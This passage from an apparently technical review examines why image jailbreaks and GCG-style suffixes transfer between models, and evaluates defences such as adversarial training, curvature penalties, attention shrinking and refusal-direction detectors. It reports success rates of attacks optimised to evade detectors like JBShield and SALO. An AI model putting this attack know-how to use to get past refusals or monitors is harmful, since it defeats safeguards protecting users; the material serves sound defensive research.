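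Gupta and colleagues explain these failures by treating an image attack as an attack on the model's representations. This classification is debatable because pixels are inputs, but the language model receives only the vectors that the projector produces from the image, and these differed greatly between models. When the team optimised those vectors directly against the language model, the attacks transferred. Text suffixes also transferred between these vision-language models, though a single suffix's success rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the target.

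#### Too many possible images

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A 512 by 512 colour image has about 10^1,900,000 possible versions, while a 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10^104. With so many possible images, the search can easily find one that exploits quirks of the attacked models. This would also explain why eight models were no harder to attack than one. If so, restricting the search should improve transfer.

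A later method supports this. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) limited the kinds of image their search could produce and made one image using a single open model. The table gives the image's average success rates on other models.

| Test | No attack | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, five open models | 41% | 71% |
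| AdvBench, five open models | 6% | 52% |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open models | 35% | 59% |
| Mixed requests, three commercial models | 20% | 32% |

The attack also changes the text of the request, which accounts for part of the gain. On AdvBench, the changed text alone succeeded 25% of the time on four of the open models. Adding an image from an unrestricted search raised this only to 30%, while adding one from the restricted search raised it to 58%. The unrestricted image worked 63% of the time on the model used to make it, so its main weakness was transfer.

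These results show that image jailbreaks can transfer between separately developed models, but they don't rule out the explanation from representations, because Cui and colleagues did not measure whether the models' representations were aligned. Their images contain patterns that look like text, and the researchers suggest that different models recognise these patterns in similar ways. If so, the patterns act as ordinary content, much like the recognisable shapes in universal perturbations used against image classifiers.

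### How reliably suffixes transfer

Zou and colleagues presented their GCG suffixes in 2023 as the first automatically generated jailbreaks to transfer reliably across many language models. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this claim on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). They made three suffixes with each of three sets of source models that Zou's team had used, then measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful responses.

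The suffixes worked on only some models. The average increase was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. All three had gone through preference training, in which developers train a model on comparisons between responses. Models that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning were generally much easier to jailbreak, though a few also resisted transferred suffixes.

Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. This is weaker evidence about the two models' geometry than it seems, because the suffixes hardly worked on the models they were made for. Those made for Llama 2 13B raised its rate of harmful responses by only 4 percentage points on average. A suffix that fails on its own model can't show whether a working one would transfer. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG rarely finds transferable suffixes for such models, not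 that none exist.

They did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports a similar split. An improved suffix developed on Vicuna 7B had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models remained low. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it may resemble GPT-3.5 more than it does the other models.

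*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports even weaker transfer from an open model to newer commercial ones. Its attacks are prompt injections, which plant instructions in material that an AI agent reads, but GCG generates them in the same way. Suffixes made on Qwen3-4B succeeded roughly 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen3 models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A universal suffix succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

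Other work reports better transfer. *SlotGCG* (2026) describes universal attack tokens made on Vicuna 7B that transfer to models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at rates similar to or above those in Zou's original tests. *SALSA* (2026) trains a generator on the suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues made for Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The generated suffixes transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which the paper takes as a sign of shared structure in the space of prompts. This claim concerns text rather than activations, so it fits the account of Gupta and colleagues.

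The newest commercial models in these tests date from 2025. Results on commercial services are also hard to attribute to the model itself because, as Meade and colleagues point out, a company may filter prompts and responses or patch its model against known suffixes without saying so.

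## What the geometry predicts about defences

If shared boundary geometry causes universal attacks, changing that geometry should stop them. The vision account makes three predictions about defences:

- Training a network to resist a few known universal perturbations should leave it open to others. The perturbations come from a subspace with many dimensions, and a few vectors cover little of it.
- Reducing the curvature that images share should make universal perturbations harder to find. In the curved-model theorem, weaker curvature raises the bound on their length. That bound only guarantees that a perturbation exists, so raising it doesn't rule out shorter ones.
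- Guarding a single refusal direction in a language model should fail if prompts can cross the boundary in several ways.

Most of the results agree with these predictions, but simpler explanations often predict the same results.

### Retraining on known perturbations

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for the VGG-F network and then trained the network for five more passes through its images. Each image had a 50% chance of having one of the ten added, scaled to the smallest size that fooled the network. They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network.

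| Network | Fooling rate of a new perturbation |
|---|---|
| Original | 93.7% |
| After one round of retraining | 76.2% |
| After a second round, with ten new perturbations | 80.0% |

More rounds did not improve on 76.2%. In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed this to the shared curved subspace, where other directions still fool the network after it has become robust to some. If the subspace has 100 dimensions, a random vector from it has on average 90% of its squared length outside the span of any ten vectors, so perfect resistance to those ten would barely weaken it.

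The flat model makes the same prediction if the normals spread over a hundred dimensions or more, so the result is evidence for many shared directions but not for curvature in particular. The second round also fits neither model well. If each round had permanently closed off ten directions, the fooling rate should have kept falling.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that the network overfits to a fixed set of perturbations. This explanation doesn't involve geometry, but it accounts for both rounds at least as well as the geometric one, since a network that has only learned to recognise ten patterns has no protection against an eleventh. Both explanations imply that the perturbations should keep changing during training.

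### Training against a changing perturbation

In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) update a single perturbation throughout training. Each step adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on perturbed images, then adjusts the perturbation, within a norm limit, to raise it. Training on CIFAR-10 ran for 80,000 steps. The table gives the accuracy of the trained networks, including their accuracy under new universal perturbations computed for each network.

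| Network and training | Clean images | New universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, training on per-image attacks | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10, universal adversarial training | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet (AlexNet), ordinary training | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet (AlexNet), universal adversarial training | 49.5% | 42.0% |

These are accuracies, so they aren't directly comparable with the fooling rates for VGG-F. But with the defence, AlexNet kept about 85% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 7% after ordinary training. It also resisted perturbations from the 2016 algorithm, which was not used in its training. So the defence worked against new perturbations and a new way of computing them.

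It did much less against attacks tailored to each image, which cut the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 17.2%. So tailored attacks could still reach the boundary for most images, but no single vector reached it for many of them at once. This is good evidence that universal perturbations depend on something images share as well as on their distance from the boundary.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the networks' accuracy, not the shape of their boundaries, so their result doesn't show whether the shared property is the normals or the curvature. The feature explanation also fits. If universal perturbations work because they contain patterns that the network associates with a class, training could teach the network to ignore those patterns. Consistent with this, the perturbations computed against the robust AlexNet had much less visible structure than those computed against the ordinary one.

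#### Why per-image training also helps

The CIFAR-10 network trained on per-image attacks kept almost all of its accuracy under universal ones. Mummadi and colleagues prove that, for a given norm limit,

average clean loss ≤ worst universal loss ≤ worst per-image loss.

The right-hand inequality holds for a boundary of any shape, because an attacker who may choose a different vector for each image may also choose the same one every time. Suppose one image changes label when the attacker adds 1 and another when the attacker subtracts 1. A per-image attacker can change both labels, but a universal attacker can change only one.

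Per-image training therefore guards against more than it needs to, which lowers accuracy on clean images. Mummadi and colleagues' method splits each batch of training images into groups and computes one perturbation per group, which brings the loss closer to the loss for universal perturbations. It made an ImageNet classifier about three times as robust to universal perturbations while reducing accuracy by no more than 5%, and the perturbations that still worked were large enough to see. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) reports that the method is about 20 times slower than ordinary training, while universal adversarial training can run with almost no extra computation.

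### Flattening the boundary

The 2017 analysis proposed suppressing the shared curved directions, possibly with a penalty during training. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) tested the broader idea of reducing curvature in general.

In the first experiment, retraining a ResNet-18 network on per-image attacks made its loss much less curved around CIFAR-10 images and nearly closed the gap in effectiveness between simple and elaborate attacks. Before retraining, the network's accuracy was 38.0% under a one-step attack and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. Afterwards, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. We would expect this from a nearly linear loss, where one step along the gradient works almost as well as twenty.

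Their theory explains why curvature should matter even for a single image. Suppose the loss must rise by c before the label changes, its gradient has length g, and its largest curvature is ν. If the loss is quadratic, the shortest perturbation that changes the label has a length of at least

(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With g = c = 1, this minimum is close to 1 when ν is near zero, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. It is exact when the gradient points along the most curved direction.

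To find out whether low curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then reduced it without training on any attacks. Their method, CURE, adds a penalty on how much the gradient changes over a short step:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ is the loss, h is the length of the step and z is a unit vector made from the signs of the gradient's entries. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with and without a 20-step attack on each image.

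| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Training on per-image attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

It seems unlikely that the defence only appears to work because it hides the gradients that attackers follow. Attacks with up to 100 steps left the WideResNet with 41.1% accuracy, and an attack that uses no gradients was less effective, leaving it with 44.5%.

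#### How close this comes to the prediction

CURE supports a causal role for curvature, but the prediction was about *shared* curvature and *universal* perturbations, and the attacks in these tests were different for each image. The inequality above implies that a universal perturbation of the same size should leave ResNet-18 with at least about 36% accuracy, but it gives the same kind of bound for any defence that works image by image, whether or not that defence reduces shared curvature.

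The CURE penalty also measures a different curvature from the theorem's. It measures how the gradient changes along a step that roughly follows the gradient, while the theorem concerns how the boundary bends in directions perpendicular to the gradient. For the score F = h₁ + h₂²/4, the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere on the h₁ axis, so the penalty at the origin is zero, but the boundary F = 1 bends towards the origin with a curvature of 0.5. In the actual networks, curvature over random directions also fell, so CURE evidently reduced curvature in more directions than its formula guarantees.

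Second derivatives also depend on the scale of the score, so multiplying a score by 10 makes them ten times larger without moving the boundary at zero. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) argues that this makes the usual curvature measures unsuitable for studying robustness, and divides them by the size of the gradient. It still proves a link between low curvature and robustness with the corrected measure. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also links the two, using limits on curvature that hold for the whole network.

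Penalising first derivatives can help too. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) reports better resistance to three kinds of per-image attack on three datasets of small images. If the scores change more slowly and the gaps between them stay the same, the boundary moves further away, whatever its shape. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that gradient penalties had not produced significant robustness on complex datasets. If a defence changes both distance and curvature, we can't tell which one mattered. A cleaner test would flatten the boundary only along the shared curved directions and then compute new universal perturbations.

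### Training language models on perturbed activations

Developers can train a language model in a similar way by adding optimised vectors to its embeddings or activations. The same inequality applies, so a model that withstands every separately chosen vector up to some length also withstands every shared vector up to that length. This doesn't guarantee that the model withstands suffixes, which are far too large to fall within such a limit. If such training does stop suffixes, it must do so by making refusals more broadly robust.

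Circuit Breakers, a related defence, trains a model to divert its internal representations of harmful content before they reach the output. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) cites a later evaluation in which a modified embedding attack succeeded 100% of the time on both released models. This result is only weak evidence about the boundary's shape, because embedding attacks are so unconstrained that they also defeat models without this training. The training may still have closed some routes across the boundary and left others open.

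In experiments by Piras and colleagues on a Mistral model with a representation-based defence, removing several refusal directions produced about five times as many jailbreaks as removing one. This increase fits the third prediction, although the defence still stopped most attempts.

### Weakening a suffix's hold on attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that universal suffixes dominate attention at the template tokens, and they used this finding to build a defence that needs no training. It ranks the contributions that the user's tokens make to the template tokens by attention weight, and shrinks the top 1% to a tenth of their size. The defence works without identifying which tokens belong to the suffix, so it can run on every prompt.

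The defence was tested on 1,500 GCG prompts, about 60% of which had succeeded without it. The success rate fell to 9.3% in Gemma 2 2B, 16.3% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 23.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by no more than about two percentage points.

This result supports the idea that suffixes work through attention, which doesn't require shared normals or curvature. The shift explanation also predicts it, because shrinking the suffix's contribution would shorten the vector it adds.

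The experiment adds to the earlier knockout tests, which also gave the suffix's share of attention back to the request. The new defence acts after the softmax, so the request's attention weights don't grow. Its success suggests that the suffix works partly through what it adds to the activation, not only by taking attention from the request. Later normalisation weakens this inference, because it rescales the whole activation and can amplify the request's remaining contribution.

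The suffixes all came from searches that didn't take the defence into account, so the results don't show how well it would work against suffixes designed to get past it. The defence should also help less against jailbreaks written in ordinary language, which seem to depend less on dominating the model's attention.

### Detectors based on refusal directions

A detector can't identify jailbreaks by a low refusal score alone, because harmless requests score low too. If plain harmful requests score 6 and harmless ones score 1, a jailbreak that lowers a harmful request's score to 1 gives it the same score as a harmless one. The detector therefore needs another signal, or must check whether the activation is unusual in some other way.

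JBShield uses two signals from the prompt's last token. The first uses a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the second uses a direction that separates a known type of jailbreak from plain harmful requests. JBShield flags a prompt only if both signals exceed their thresholds. Its original evaluation reported that no GCG attack succeeded on Llama 3 8B, even when attackers accounted for the detector. In May 2026, Derya and Sunar reported that suffixes optimised against the detector succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings, and 53.4% in the setting where they worked best.

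This failure matches the third prediction, since JBShield monitors one direction per signal. But the failure is weak evidence for the geometry, because attackers who can measure a fixed test's result can often find inputs that pass it, whether the test uses activations or plain text.

#### A detector with more measurements

Derya and Sunar's replacement measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at the last five tokens in each of three layers, giving 15 numbers. It compares this profile with the typical profiles of harmless and plain harmful prompts, and flags a prompt that is far from both. The distance accounts for how much each number normally varies. For example, if a group has standard deviations of 2 and 1 along two axes, a point 2 units from the centre along each axis is 1 standard deviation away on the first and 2 on the second, so its distance is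 √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2.

The table compares the share of jailbreaks that the two detectors caught in Llama 3 8B. The new detector's threshold allows about 5% false alarms. AutoDAN and PAIR search automatically for jailbreaks written in fluent language.

| Attack | JBShield | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Suffixes optimised against JBShield | About 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
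| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| Requests encoded in Base64 | 97% | 100% |

JBShield does well on the standard attacks partly because it learns from about 30 examples of each type, whereas the new detector learns from none. However, Derya and Sunar designed the new detector after studying the suffixes that had beaten JBShield, so its results on other attacks are a better guide to how well it generalises than its 100% on those suffixes.

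Those results suggest that the refusal direction carries useful information about many attacks, but less about fluent ones. This fits the earlier evidence that jailbreaks in ordinary language work more by changing how the model interprets a request.

When Derya and Sunar optimised suffixes against the new detector, the best success rate was 7%, and the search took 13 times as many steps. They attribute this to a conflict between suppressing refusal and looking harmless, because they measured harmless prompts aligning positively with the refusal direction and harmful ones negatively. But they define that direction as the harmful average minus the harmless average, so harmful prompts must score higher along it on average, by exactly its squared length. A sign must therefore have changed somewhere. With the sign corrected, suppressing refusal would move a prompt towards the harmless profile,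 and the proposed conflict would disappear. The success rate may instead have been low because the search had to match 15 numbers at once within 600 steps. The tests also cover only one model.

#### Reading the request before the suffix

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the refusal signal throughout the prompt. They took 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differed mainly in one key word, and copied activations from the harmful prompt in each pair into the harmless one. Apart from copying at the key word itself, they caused refusals most often by copying activations just after it, in the middle layers. The effect was weaker at the last token.

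A suffix can't change those earlier activations, so the team's detector, SALO, reads the activations at every token across a range of layers and responds to the strongest local pattern. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts that included no known jailbreaks. The table gives the share of attacks caught at thresholds that allow 10% false alarms on XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless prompts that look harmful.

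| Attack and detector | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, SALO | 88.3% | 96.5% | 85.4% |
| GCG, linear probe | 82.9% | 71.0% | 64.2% |
| GCG, perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoDAN, SALO | 98.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| AutoDAN, linear probe | 99.2% | 32.0% | 98.8% |
| AutoDAN, perplexity filter | 32.8% | 0% | 67.2% |

SALO succeeded against both attacks without having seen either in training. The GCG results are weak evidence about refusal geometry, though, because the perplexity filter caught every GCG prompt by checking only how improbable the text was.

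AutoDAN is a harder test because its prompts read naturally. SALO's results on it support the view that a model can still register harm in a request it goes on to answer. The harm signal seems to be confined to a few positions in the prompt. When Hu and colleagues averaged over positions instead of taking the strongest signal, detection of AutoDAN in Llama fell from 100% to zero.

SALO still caught 84.3% of suffixes optimised to evade it, and only 7% of the attacks produced harmful answers. The suffixes that got past it often garbled the request so badly that the model answered a different question. Hu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't remove the refusal signal without removing the harmful meaning. That may be too strong, because their search prioritised evading the detector over getting a harmful answer.

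The detector also depends on the model recognising harm. Hu and colleagues warn that it may miss encoded requests that the model fails to decode. Derya and Sunar's detector caught all the Base64 requests in its test, probably because it looks for unusual activations and doesn't need the model to understand the request.
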